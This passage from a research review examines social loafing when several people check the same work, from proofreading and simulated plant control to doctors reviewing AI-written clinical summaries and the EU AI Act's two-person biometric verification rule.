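Shimakura and Tanaka got the opposite result in a second task, where each person checked something different. People sorted plastic bottles, and one checker verified the sorting, another the number, another the labels and another the sizes. Detection rose with the number of checkers. We would expect this if people work harder when nobody else is covering their part, but each new checker may also have caught a kind of error that nobody had been checking for.

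Masuda and colleagues describe a similar result with technical drawings. Shimadate and colleagues (2008) found that two checkers detected more errors when each was responsible for different kinds of error than when both looked for everything. Both arrangements used two checkers, so the gain did not come from adding one. It could have come from less loafing or from each checker having fewer things to look for at once.

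### Knowing that someone else will check

An experimenter can isolate one cause of loafing by giving everyone the same text and changing only what they believe about other checkers. Shigemori (2012) did roughly this with a proofreading task. Some people believed that two others would check the text after them, some that two others already had, and some that one person had checked it before them and another would check it after. Masuda and colleagues report that people slacked in all three positions, but they do not say by how much, or whether the readers thought anyone could trace their work to them. The result supports redundancy as a cause of loafing, but it does not show whether being identifiable would have prevented it.

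Conte and Jacobs (1997), in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, also varied a person's position among several checks in a routine error-checking task. They found that a backup could strengthen or weaken a person's sense of accountability, depending on its state. Accountability could make people more accurate and lead them to spend longer on the task. An organisation may therefore be able to keep a second check without people reducing their effort, if they still feel accountable for their own part.

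Masuda and colleagues ran a larger experiment in which 209 students searched for four Japanese characters on a computer screen. There were 72 targets among many similar characters. Some students checked the screens once. In the other conditions, either the same student or a different one checked them again, with the first checker's marks either shown in red or hidden.

First checkers who knew that someone else would follow them did not differ significantly from the other students in misses, false alarms or time. This appears to conflict with Shigemori's result, but the experiment could easily have failed to detect loafing of a typical size. It had only about 27 usable first checks in each condition, and the average loss in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis would have added only three or four misses.

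People missed fewer targets with every kind of double check than with a single check. Two people missed fewer than one person checking twice when the marks from the first check were visible, but did about equally well when the marks were hidden. So part of the benefit of a second checker may come from checking again from the beginning, which the first checker could also do if someone removed the old marks.

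Students did the second check faster when they could see the marks from the first check, but they also had fewer characters left to click, so their speed may not be a sign of loafing. Masuda and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the visible marks made people try less hard or drew their eyes towards characters someone had already found.

The scoring also made double-checking look better than it would in practice. Masuda and colleagues counted a miss only if both checks missed the target, and a false alarm only if both checks marked the same wrong character. There were no false alarms when the marks were hidden, which is unsurprising because the same mistake had to occur in both checks. In real checking, an organisation has to either accept or reject marks made by only one person, unless someone checks those marks again.

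### Second checks at work

McMullan, Urwin and colleagues (2023), in *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks*, reviewed nine studies from outside healthcare, four of which used proofreading or visual search. None found that two people detected errors better than one. This is hard to reconcile with the results from Nihei and Masuda, where two people clearly found more. The results may depend on what each study counted as a one-person check, since two of Masuda's students did no better than one who checked twice without seeing the marks from the first check.

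Medication checks give mixed results too. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* describes a randomised simulation by Douglass and colleagues (2018), in which double-checking was better than single-checking at catching a wrong vial and, by a smaller margin, a more complex dosing error. In a more recent randomised simulation, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), independent double-checking helped experienced nurses find errors, but not early-career nurses, and took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The researchers consider independent double-checking vulnerable to loafing, but the difference between experienced and early-career nurses could equally come from differences in knowledge.

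In January 2016, Kyoto University Hospital stopped requiring a second nurse to check oral medicines other than narcotics. Matsumura found that incident reports fell from 1,421 in the nine months before the change to 1,354 in the nine months after. The number of reports is a poor measure of errors on its own, because removing the second nurse also removed someone who might notice and report them. More serious incidents, which are harder to overlook, fell from 27 to 18. These numbers are small and the hospital had no comparison group, but there is no sign in them that the second check had been preventing much harm.

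## Do two people check an automated system better than one?

In a 2016 experiment in Berlin, Cymek and colleagues found that people who believed a partner was checking the same automated system made a quarter fewer checks than people working alone. Two partners together checked somewhat more of the system's decisions than one person did, but the difference could have been due to chance. Related experiments suggest that people keep checking if they expect feedback on their own results.

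### Three jobs in a control room

In the 2016 experiment, 36 people, all but one of them students, ran part of a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes, doing three jobs at once. In one, the screen showed how much of a chemical the plant had and how much it needed, and the operator had ten seconds to work out the difference in their head and type it in. In another, the operator changed the fluid in two cooling vessels by opening and closing valves in the right order.

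The remaining job was to check an automated system that ran the plant's reaction chambers. The system showed one chamber at a time, with a diagnosis, such as "temperature high", and the action it was about to take. The operator could cross-check the diagnosis by clicking buttons to see the raw readings behind it, such as temperature and pressure. Every diagnosis depended on two readings, so a full cross-check required opening both. If they contradicted the diagnosis, the operator was supposed to switch the chamber to manual control.

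If an operator did nothing for five seconds, the chamber disappeared and the chance to check it was lost. Another chamber appeared a few seconds later. Skipping a check therefore took no effort, and operators always had something else to do in their other two jobs.

Some participants worked alone on all three jobs. The others met a partner, who sat at the next workstation behind a partition. They were told that each was solely responsible for the arithmetic and the coolant, but that they shared responsibility for checking the automation. The researchers would evaluate only the team's performance, and a failure caught by either partner would count for both. Partners couldn't talk or see each other's checks, so poor coordination can't explain why people with partners made fewer checks.

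The computer logged every click, so the researchers could tell when an operator had not looked, which they couldn't have learned from a missed signal alone. They couldn't tell how carefully an operator read what he did open. This limitation matters because *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) reports that people who inspected circuit boards after a robot uncovered nearly all of each board but found fewer of the defects the robot had missed than people working alone did.

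### A quarter fewer checks

The automated system made 144 decisions during the session. The table shows how many of them people fully checked, and what the pooled-detection formula predicts for two people who skip decisions independently.

| Who checked | Fully checked, of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112.3 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 84.6 | 59% |
| Two partners combined | 125.0 | 87% |
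| Predicted for two people at the solo rate | 137.0 | 95% |
| Predicted for two people at the partners' rate | 119.5 | 83% |

One person covered 112 decisions. A second person checking at the solo rate should have added about 25 more, but the real partners added about 13, half as many. Neither partner fully checked the remaining 19 decisions, whereas two people checking at the solo rate would have left 7.

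Pairs did slightly better than the formula predicts from the partners' individual rates. By chance, partners may have skipped different decisions, or the most diligent people may have sat beside the least diligent. With so few pairs, either could easily add five decisions to the average.

The data from Cymek and colleagues don't establish that loafing fully cancelled the gain from a second person in this study, although their abstract says that it can. The difference between pairs and people working alone was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18), but the reported test is compatible with anything from a pair covering 6 fewer decisions than one person to covering 31 more. That range includes both no gain and the full gain of 25 decisions.

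The researchers' analysis of the team scores is also unclear, which makes the comparison even less certain. The test is reported as *F*(1, 34), where 34 should be the number of independent scores minus two, one for each condition. Eighteen people working alone and nine pairs would give 27 scores, so the number would be 25. The researchers may have combined the participants into more than nine pairs, or entered each pair's score twice, once for each member. Entering the scores twice would make the result look more precise than it was. Counting each pair once would then reduce *F* from 1.91 to between 0.9 and 1.9. The difference would still not be significant, but the range of plausible benefits would be wider.

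The evidence for a loss of individual effort is stronger, because that comparison uses one score per person and was significant (*p* = 0.03). If each condition had 18 people, the drop of 27.7 checks is about 0.74 standard deviations, well above the average of 0.44 in Karau and Williams's meta-analysis. But the sample is too small to estimate the drop precisely, and the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 53 checks.

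### Opposite trends over 48 minutes

Cymek and colleagues divided the session into 12 blocks of about four minutes. People working alone checked slightly more as time went on, while people with a partner checked slightly less. In the first two blocks, pairs covered more decisions than one person. Their lead then shrank, mainly because the people working alone had improved, and almost vanished except in the ninth block.

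The researchers suggest that people working alone improved through practice. Partners had the same practice. If it also made checking easier for them, their effort may have dropped by more than their count did. Tiredness is a poor explanation for the difference between the two groups, because everyone worked for the same time on the same three jobs.

This is some of the best evidence that loafing can grow during a session of ordinary length. The Dutch students who worked through the night showed a gap on the digit task only after seven hours. In the plant, the gap widened in less than an hour, perhaps because operators had two other jobs competing for their attention. A 48-minute session is too short to show whether the gap would keep widening over a shift, and the researchers call for longer sessions.

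### Checking a machine that never fails

The automated system made no mistakes during the session. The researchers had told participants that it was quite reliable but not perfect, and they wanted to reproduce the trust people develop in a machine that is almost always right.

People often stop checking an automated system, even when they work alone. Researchers call this complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions require that a person monitors the system less often than they should and that performance failures follow. Complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems. It may develop through learned carelessness, in which someone skips a check, nothing goes wrong, and the next check seems less worthwhile.

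Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested how relying on a machine affects what people miss in a simulated flight task. Eighty students had to notice when gauges entered a red zone or when their aircraft passed marked points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events but left out six of them. According to *Automation*, a report for NASA, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events and students without it missed 0.18, although both groups had the same gauges and map. The aid still helped overall. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it.

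Complacency by itself doesn't explain the Berlin result, because people working alone used the same faultless machine and checked more as the session went on. But it may have combined with loafing. An operator with a partner has two reasons to think skipping a check is safe, since the machine is probably right and the partner may be checking.

Experiencing a few missed alarms in training might not have helped the Berlin operators much, because they were checking diagnoses. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 people on a plant simulation with an alarm and diagnosis system. Some experienced missed alarms during training, while others only heard that failures might occur. Those who experienced missed alarms were less complacent about the alarms than the others, but no less so about the system's diagnoses.

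The machine in the 2016 experiment never failed, so the experiment counted skipped checks, not undetected failures. If failures had been spread randomly over the 144 decisions, and everyone who opened both readings had recognised a failure, people would have missed 22% of failures when working alone and 41% with a partner. The real gap might be smaller, because an operator who opened only one reading was not counted as making a full check, yet one reading can be enough to expose a wrong diagnosis.

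### When the automation did fail

Other experiments in the same line of research included failures of the automation. In 2007, Domeinski, Wagner and colleagues compared people checking a simulated plant alone with people who believed they had a partner. According to Cymek and colleagues, those who believed they had a partner checked less and were more likely to overlook a failure.

Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, found the same with 46 participants. Those who believed a crewmate was monitoring with them did fewer cross-checks than people working alone and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. The loss was smaller in a third condition, where participants also had a crewmate but knew beforehand that the experimenters would track each person's monitoring and give them feedback.

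Neither study compared a pair's combined performance with that of one person. The people working alone had checked so thoroughly that the comparison would have revealed little. If one operator already checks 98 of 100 decisions, a second can add at most two more. The 2016 experiment left more room for improvement, but it included no failures, so it couldn't show whether a pair would find more of them.

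Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which participants cross-checked an automated system alongside other work, either alone or with a partner. Some of those with a partner heard that the researchers would evaluate only the team, while the rest expected individual feedback after the session. Participants who expected only a team evaluation did significantly fewer cross-checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer failures. Even together, the two partners found no more failures than one person working alone. Participants who expected individual feedback checked about as often as people working alone and found about as many failures, and pairs then had an advantage.

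A 25% loss per person does not by itself explain why teams did no better than individuals. Suppose a person working alone finds eight of every nine failures. If each partner in a team finds 25% fewer, or six of nine, and they miss failures independently, together they find eight of nine, the same as one person alone. If people working alone found less than that, two independent partners should have beaten them. So either the people working alone were already finding nearly everything, or partners tended to miss the same failures, or the comparison was too imprecise to show a modest advantage.

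The effect of feedback fits the quadrant experiment by Harkins and Petty, in which people who shared a quadrant kept watching it if their responses were identifiable. In the Berlin experiments, people also kept checking when someone else was doing the same work, if they knew they would hear about their own results. The prospect of feedback must have motivated them, since the feedback itself came too late to help them find failures during the session.

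These results favour individual evaluation as the more practical way to reduce loafing, but they don't rule out dispensability as a cause. The Berlin researchers could test it by giving each partner different chambers to check while still evaluating only the team. This would match the condition in which anonymous watchers had their own quadrants. If those operators checked as often as people working alone, being needed would be enough to keep them checking, even without individual feedback.

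### Crews in a simulated cockpit

The aviation study *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka and colleagues, 2000) found that adding a second person did not reduce errors with automation. Teams and individuals were equally likely to miss events the automation failed to announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong instructions (commission errors).

Skitka's NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment. It used a version of the flight task with 144 students, who formed 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews. The automated aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. On average, they made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, and the two kinds of crew did not differ significantly.

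The pairs did worse than expected if two people miss events independently. When one person misses an average of 1.85 of six events, both members of such a pair should miss only about 0.6 of the six. With 48 crews of each size, the experiment was large enough to detect a gain of that size.

Loafing is one explanation. Skitka cites the 1989 study by Harkins and Szymanski, in which people made more than twice as many errors watching for brief flashes in groups of three as they did alone. But the way the crews divided the work could also have cancelled the benefit of a second person. Only the pilot could press the buttons, and the co-pilot had 75 multiplication problems to work through while helping to monitor the instruments. The co-pilot may have slacked, been too busy with the multiplication, or noticed an event and failed to speak up in time. Or the co-pilot may have caught several events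 while the pilot became less attentive. Nobody measured how often each of them checked the gauges, so all of these explanations remain possible.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about aircrews in 2001. The NASA report mentions a companion study that tested pilots only in two-person crews. If this was the study that Mosier's team published, the team had to compare those crews with individuals from other experiments, which may have differed in more than the number of people.

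Skitka's experiment also tested ways to get students to check more. Neither telling them that they had to verify the aid's instructions nor adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen significantly reduced errors. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand reduced commission errors from an average of 3.84 with ordinary training to 2.59, but had no effect on omission errors. Unlike a wrong instruction, which people can question, an event that the aid fails to announce gives them no cue to look at the gauges.

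### Loafing or a sensible use of attention

An operator who has three jobs and shares one of them with a partner has a good reason to do less of the shared job. If the partner fully checks 59% of the automation's decisions, the operator's own checks add to the team's coverage only in the remaining 41%. Time spent on the arithmetic is as useful as before, because nobody else is doing it. The operator might therefore help the plant most by moving some attention from the checks to the arithmetic.

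Cymek and colleagues collected scores on the participants' other two jobs but did not report them, so their experiment can't show whether people with a partner moved their effort to those jobs or simply tried less hard. The participants' own accounts don't help much either. People with a partner felt less solely responsible for the monitoring, as the researchers intended, but they did not differ significantly from people working alone in how motivated or how liable they felt.

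A later study by Cymek and Manzey (2022) does address the question. A second person checked the quality of chemicals after a first, while also doing other jobs. Cymek reports that when second checkers could see the ratings of a highly reliable first checker, they did substantially less checking but put no more effort into the parallel job that was theirs alone. This looks more like loafing than a better division of attention. But people have much better grounds for relying on a colleague when they can see his nearly faultless ratings than when they know only that he is there, so the result may not apply to the 2016 experiment.

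When the ratings were hidden, neither the first nor the second checker loafed. The simplest account of the 2016 result doesn't easily explain this, because the partners in that experiment couldn't see each other's checks either. One difference is that the 2016 partners believed they were checking at the same time, whereas the later participants worked one after the other, but it is not clear why this should matter so much. In both versions of the later experiment, teams checked more chemicals and found more defects than people working alone.

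Results are mixed when people have no other task. Cymek had 60 people do nothing but search blurred images for a rare letter. Those in teams learned that only their combined performance would count and that their partner would not see their marks. They searched about as much of each image, for about as long, as people working alone, and teams found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for one person. The similar effort fits the idea that people check less when something else needs their attention, but the sample was too small to detect anything but a large difference between groups. In a document-checking study that Cymek also describes, people did ease off without a competing task, spending less time and missing more errors after a highly reliable colleague had already checked the text.

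The effect of individual feedback doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that people with a partner were able to check more, so the other jobs hadn't overwhelmed them. But feedback on monitoring also gives people a reason to move attention back to monitoring. If their arithmetic got worse when their checking recovered, they had been dividing their attention all along, but if it stayed the same, they probably had effort to spare.

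Even if each partner's decision to check less was sensible, together they used their checks badly. In 2016, partners did 169 full checks but covered only 125 decisions, because both checked the same 44. If they had taken turns, they could have covered all 144 decisions with 72 checks each, fewer than they actually did. But nobody would then have rechecked a reading that the assigned partner had opened and misread.

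## Do these findings carry over to checking AI output?

The findings probably carry over in part. When two people check the same AI output, their work overlaps as it did for watchers who shared a quadrant, and usually nobody knows how many errors they missed. But the checkers' names are often recorded, errors can be much more common than signals in a vigilance experiment, and finding an error takes knowledge as well as attention. Little direct evidence exists because most experiments on checking AI output have not compared one human checker with two.

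Two doctors at a hospital might both read an AI-drafted summary of each patient's stay before it goes to the patient's family doctor. The hospital would correct an error if either doctor reported it. The table compares their situation with the experiments in which people loafed.

| Condition | In the laboratory | Two doctors checking AI summaries | Likely effect on loafing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Nobody could trace a response | Software records who approved what | Less, if someone audits the approvals |
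| Overlap | Several people watched the same area | Both read the whole summary | About the same |
| Dullness | Simple, repetitive tasks | Varied text, but a heavy workload | Unclear |
| Stakes | Little depended on the result | An error could harm a patient | Perhaps slightly less |
| Known standard | The experimenter knew the number of signals | Nobody knows the number of errors | More |
| Rarity of errors | Few signals, or none | Varies with the system | More as the AI improves |
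| Other checkers' verdicts | Usually hidden | Often visible | More for whoever reads second |

### Signatures, overlap and workload

A signature identifies the doctor who approved a summary, but it doesn't show how carefully they checked it. A doctor who approves a summary without opening it leaves the same record as one who reads every line and finds nothing wrong. If Harkins is right about evaluation, signatures will reduce loafing much more when someone rechecks a sample of approved summaries and tells each doctor what they missed.

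The doctors' work overlaps completely if both read everything, and less if one checks the medicines and the other the medical history. Other people who handle the work later may add to the overlap. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) reports a survey in which 187 respondents (18.9%) described colleagues who skipped checking AI output and left the recipient to verify or redo it. Fourteen objected to messages that only asked them to "please verify". The survey can't show how often senders skip a check because they count on the recipient, but the temptation to do so is clear. The two doctors might likewise assume that the family doctor will notice anything odd.

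Programmers face a similar problem. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) quotes code reviewers who felt they were the first person to look at the AI-written code a colleague had sent them. Some organisations now have a rule that whoever submits code is responsible for it, even if an AI wrote it, which gives that person a reason to check it before the reviewers do.

The same discussions include a team of six reviewers who received 30 proposed code changes a day. The Conversation's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (2026), which draws on interviews in several organisations, describes overloaded experts and warns that the junior staff who replace them may sign off AI content faster. Reading summaries is more varied than watching a clock, and doctors can set their own pace, so monotony may affect them less than workload does. In the Berlin experiments, loafing was clearest when people had other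 tasks, as doctors usually do.

There is only weak evidence that people loaf less when a patient's health is at stake. Torka and colleagues found no reliable difference between more and less meaningful tasks. Money may not help much either. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026), 2,784 people verified figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports, and a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference.

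People flagged fewer errors and accepted more wrong figures when flagging an error also required the small extra effort of typing in the correct figure. These people worked alone, and a partner could plausibly make the problem worse. Rewriting a faulty paragraph takes longer than approving it, and if two doctors are checking it, each can hope that the other will do the rewriting.

### How many errors there are to find

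Current AI systems still make enough mistakes in medical notes that a careful reader would often find one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which turn a conversation into a clinical note. They then used AI models to search the 565 notes for errors and to try to refute each one. In 31.3% of the notes, at least one error withstood this check. Two doctors, one of them an author, reviewed separate samples of these errors and upheld 32 of 33.

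How rare errors seem depends on whether one counts by sentence or by note. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which 50 doctors found invented content in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. By sentence, such errors are nearly as rare as the skipped steps on Mackworth's clock. But if they occur independently, a note of 25 sentences has a 31% chance of containing at least one.

Error rates differ for other kinds of output. In November 2026 NPR reported a test of seven chatbots in which 14% of answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an older open model answered 1,664 questions from patients' records, and an automated grader marked 78 answers (4.7%) as incorrect.

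The vigilance findings apply best when someone checks a long series of short items that are nearly always right, such as labels or extracted values. They also apply when someone is looking only for serious errors, which are rarer than errors in general. They apply less well when a third of the notes contain a mistake, because the doctors find mistakes often enough to be reminded that checking is worthwhile. If a better system cut the rate to one note in a hundred, each doctor would have good reason to trust the system and little chance to learn whether the other was still reading carefully.

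Counting errors also requires a standard, and people disagree about what it should be. When Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer a strict instruction, it confirmed 9.3% of the suspected errors in a sample, compared with 79.0% under a lenient instruction. The share of notes with a confirmed error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard.

Doctors also disagree about which omissions matter. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians independently judged 250 facts that a program had flagged as possible errors of omission in 25 AI-written hospital summaries. At least one clinician considered the omission important in 141 cases, but both did in only 71. So if only one of our doctors reports an omission, the other may have missed it or noticed it and thought it didn't matter.

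Without an agreed count of errors, the doctors can't judge how well they do, individually or as a pair. Harkins and Szymanski eliminated loafing by giving groups a standard for their combined result. A hospital could create such a standard by planting known errors in some of the drafts, as long as it removed any the doctors missed before sending out the summaries.

### Sentences that look right

Anyone who looks at the right moment can see a dot on a screen, so a missed dot usually points to a lapse of attention or a strict criterion for reporting one, but a false sentence can look exactly like a true one. In one of the telephone consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. One scribe's note still included a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. A reader could catch the mistake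 only by knowing that the consultation took place by telephone or by checking the note against what was said.

A doctor could therefore read every word of a summary attentively and still loaf by not opening the patient's record. In the simulated chemical plant, operators with a partner similarly opened fewer of the raw readings. The time a doctor spends on a summary would be a poor measure of effort, and a log of the records they opened would be better.

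Omissions are even harder to notice, because the page contains nothing to question. They made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in several earlier audits that Fox and colleagues compare. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a companion to their study, cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed notes without the source document and caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions. If each of our two doctors caught 30%, and they missed omissions independently, together they would catch 51%. A manager might blame loafing for the rest, even though both doctors had done their best with the notes they were given.

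More effort is also of limited use when a checker lacks the relevant knowledge. A doctor who doesn't know that two drugs interact badly won't learn it by rereading the sentence that lists them, and a second doctor with the same training is likely to miss the problem too. Even people with relevant expertise often go along with a wrong suggestion. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made judgements about tutoring with the help of AI labels. When the label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the members of the public 75.5%. People who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

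Difficulty could, however, reduce loafing. Harkins and Petty's participants didn't loaf when they had to think of uses for a doorknob, apparently because they expected others to have different ideas. A cardiologist who doubts that a colleague would spot a mistake about heart drugs has a similar reason to keep reading.

### Inspecting after a robot

The experiment closest to the doctors' situation comes from *Lean back or lean in?*, in which Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Twenty-two students worked alone. The other 20 worked after a robot arm that appeared to photograph and inspect each board and mark its faults, though the researchers had set the marks themselves. The images were blurred, and students used the mouse to sharpen one small area at a time, so the computer could record where they looked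 and for how long.

The images came in four blocks with 24 defects each. The robot marked every defect in the first three blocks, but only 19 in the last. Students who followed the robot found an average of 3.3 of the five unmarked defects, and students working alone found 4.2 of the same five. Yet both groups uncovered about 90% of each image, took about equally long and reported trying hard. The researchers suggest that those who followed the robot kept moving the mouse but paid less attention to what it revealed.

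The evidence for this loss is not very strong. The reported *p*-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07, just short of conventional significance.

The rarity of unmarked defects could also explain the result without any loss of motivation, because people tend to overlook rare targets even when they are trying. Students working alone had to find 24 defects in every block, while those who followed the robot saw 72 marked defects and no unmarked ones before the last block. Doctors would face the same problem if an AI checker had already corrected most of the errors in a summary before they read it.

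Even so, the robot helped. If the students left its correct marks in place, robot and student together missed 1.7 of the 24 defects in the last block, while students working alone typically missed nearly five per block.

Cymek also ran a version of the letter search in which 57 participants worked alone or went first or second in a pair. Those who went second saw marks that supposedly came from their human partner. The marks were correct for three blocks and then stopped. In the last block, the people who went second found 3.1 of the nine unmarked targets, almost as many as the 3.2 found by people working alone.

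The second inspectors may have avoided a loss in performance because 80 images without a single mark are a fairly obvious warning. There was no such warning with the robot, which still marked most of the defects. An AI summary with one wrong dose on an otherwise accurate page is more like the robot's work.

Seeing a partner's marks did affect how people worked. First inspectors, who knew a partner would see their marks, spent 8.9 seconds on each image, compared with 7.6 for people working alone and 7.0 for second inspectors. Only the difference between first and second inspectors was statistically significant. Second inspectors also raised fewer false alarms than first inspectors, averaging 0.4 compared with 3.8. If doctors behave the same way, the first reader will try harder when a colleague will see the corrections, and the second will add few of their own.

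Hiding the marks made little difference to how many targets the pair found together. Pairs found 67% of the targets in the last block with visible marks, and 70% in the corresponding block of the earlier experiment, where the marks were hidden. Cymek also cites a Dutch study of breast screening, in which hiding the first radiologist's verdict from the second slightly increased both detection and false alarms.

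### Relying on a colleague or on the machine

When two doctors check the same AI-written summary, one may skim it because they are counting on the other doctor, which is social loafing, or on the AI system, which is overreliance. These problems need different remedies. Dividing the summary so that each doctor is the only one checking their part could reduce loafing, but it wouldn't make either doctor trust the AI less.

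To separate these causes, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other constant. The 2016 plant experiment did this by giving only some people a partner. *Lean back or lean in?* changed the machine's role and had no human partner, so it can't show how much people rely on a colleague. *AI Knows Best?* and the study by Beck and colleagues can't show this either.

An experiment with teams also suggests that AI assistance itself can reduce error-finding. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams that tried to reproduce published social science results and find coding errors. Teams without AI found significantly more major errors than teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant. Both kinds of team had several members, so having human colleagues doesn't explain the difference. The ChatGPT models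 were much weaker than today's. No one worked alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether researchers also loafed on each other.

People don't always over-rely on AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed court cases with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes and generally did better than either unassisted people or the assistant alone.

The label on AI output may affect both kinds of reliance. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave managers in finance and human resources the same five documents with planted errors and told them that the documents came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference.

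Of the managers surveyed, 23% worked in organisations that already listed AI agents on their organisation charts. When these managers believed an AI employee had written the documents, they caught 16% fewer errors than when they believed an AI tool had. They were also 44% more likely to ask for another review, and they held themselves less responsible for mistakes. They seem to have been passing the checking on to colleagues.

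This result comes from a small subgroup, so it needs replication. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 813 responses as reliable. If 23% of those came from such organisations, each label had about 60 managers. It also reports that 98% of managers in the control group asked for another review when it was free, but only 45% did when it carried a cost.

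People don't always shift responsibility to a machine. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), people imagined approving loans with either an AI system or a colleague, and they took more responsibility for a bad outcome when their partner was an AI. Perhaps people think of an AI system as their own tool unless their employer presents it as a member of staff. However, how responsible people feel in an imagined scenario is weak evidence of how carefully they would check.

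No published study appears to have varied the number of human checkers, their anonymity and the AI's error rate together. Nosratabadi (2026), in *Data for "The Teammate Trap"*, describes an experiment with 400 people that varied accountability and whether the AI was called a tool or a teammate, but not the number of human checkers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on artificial verification tasks.

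### Machines as co-checkers

The hospital could replace one of the doctors with a second AI system that checks the drafts and doesn't get bored or tired. But the best configurations in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* caught only 24.6% to 36.9% of planted omissions, about the same as the physicians who worked without the source. A program designed to find omissions can do better. In the study with 250 suspected omissions, at least one clinician confirmed 141 of *OmitEHR*'s suggestions, compared with 83 of the 250 from a pipeline built on a general AI model.

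A checking system may also miss the same errors as the system that wrote the draft, and agreement between them can mislead people. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who answered questions with advice from two AI systems. The teams abandoned a correct answer on the systems' advice only 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when both systems agreed on a wrong answer. An AI checker's approval of an AI draft could reassure a doctor in the same way.

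Some models are also influenced by other models' answers. In *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.4's accuracy fell sharply when researchers attributed a wrong answer to other agents, while another model was unaffected in all 15 conditions. The paper calls this loafing, but it looks more like conformity because the models had no tiring work to avoid. A hospital could prevent it by hiding other verdicts from the checking system.

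Keeping verdicts separate may help people too. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares two arrangements. In one, a person sees the AI's advice before deciding. In the other, the person and the AI decide independently, and a second person settles any disagreement. The independent arrangement did better in the study's data, but in the study's mathematical model, advice can do better when people are reasonably good at telling right advice from wrong.

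Suppose that the doctors and the AI checker each find 80% of errors and wrongly flag 5% of sound sentences, all independently. Two checkers would find 96% of the errors and wrongly flag almost 10% of the sound sentences if either report counted. If a second doctor instead settled disagreements between the first doctor and the AI, they would find 90% of the errors and wrongly flag 0.7% of the sound sentences. This finds fewer errors but avoids much wasted correction. It also gives the second doctor less reason to loaf, because that doctor reads only disputed sentences and knows that the decision is theirs. But nobody rechecks a sentence when the first doctor and the AI both miss an error in it.

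*Tool and Trainer?* (2025) combined cancer diagnoses that people had made from medical images while working separately. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8% of the time and the combined diagnoses 70.5%. If three such people erred independently, their majority verdict would be right 75.6% of the time. The shortfall gives an idea of how much shared errors matter. Loafing can't explain it, because the groups existed only in the analysis. People who had AI help during the task made more varied errors, so combining their diagnoses improved accuracy more. Sharing an AI system therefore doesn't always lead people to make the same mistakes.

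### Two people for a biometric match

The EU AI Act will require a second person to check some AI output. Article 14(5) covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing a face on camera footage with a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be. EU or national law can also waive the requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

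In 2026 the EU postponed the rule from 2 August of that year to 2 December 2027 (Joinble, *EU Digital Omnibus*). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Both people must confirm a match, so a wrong match leads to action only if both accept it. If each rejects 80% of wrong matches independently, both will accept 4%. At the level that Swain and Guttmann call high dependence, both will accept 12%. High dependence is plausible here because the system looks for the most similar face in the database, so a wrong match is likely to be a lookalike who could fool both people however carefully they compared the pictures.

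The requirement to verify separately should discourage one person from copying the other. The recitals allow one of the two to be the system's operator and suggest that it could be enough for the system to log both verifications automatically. A log would make each person identifiable but show only that both had clicked "confirm". The Berlin experiments suggest also telling each person how they did individually, which an organisation could do by mixing in matches it knows to be wrong. The case for hiding the first verdict from the second person is weaker, since Cymek's pairs did about equally well whether or not it was hidden.

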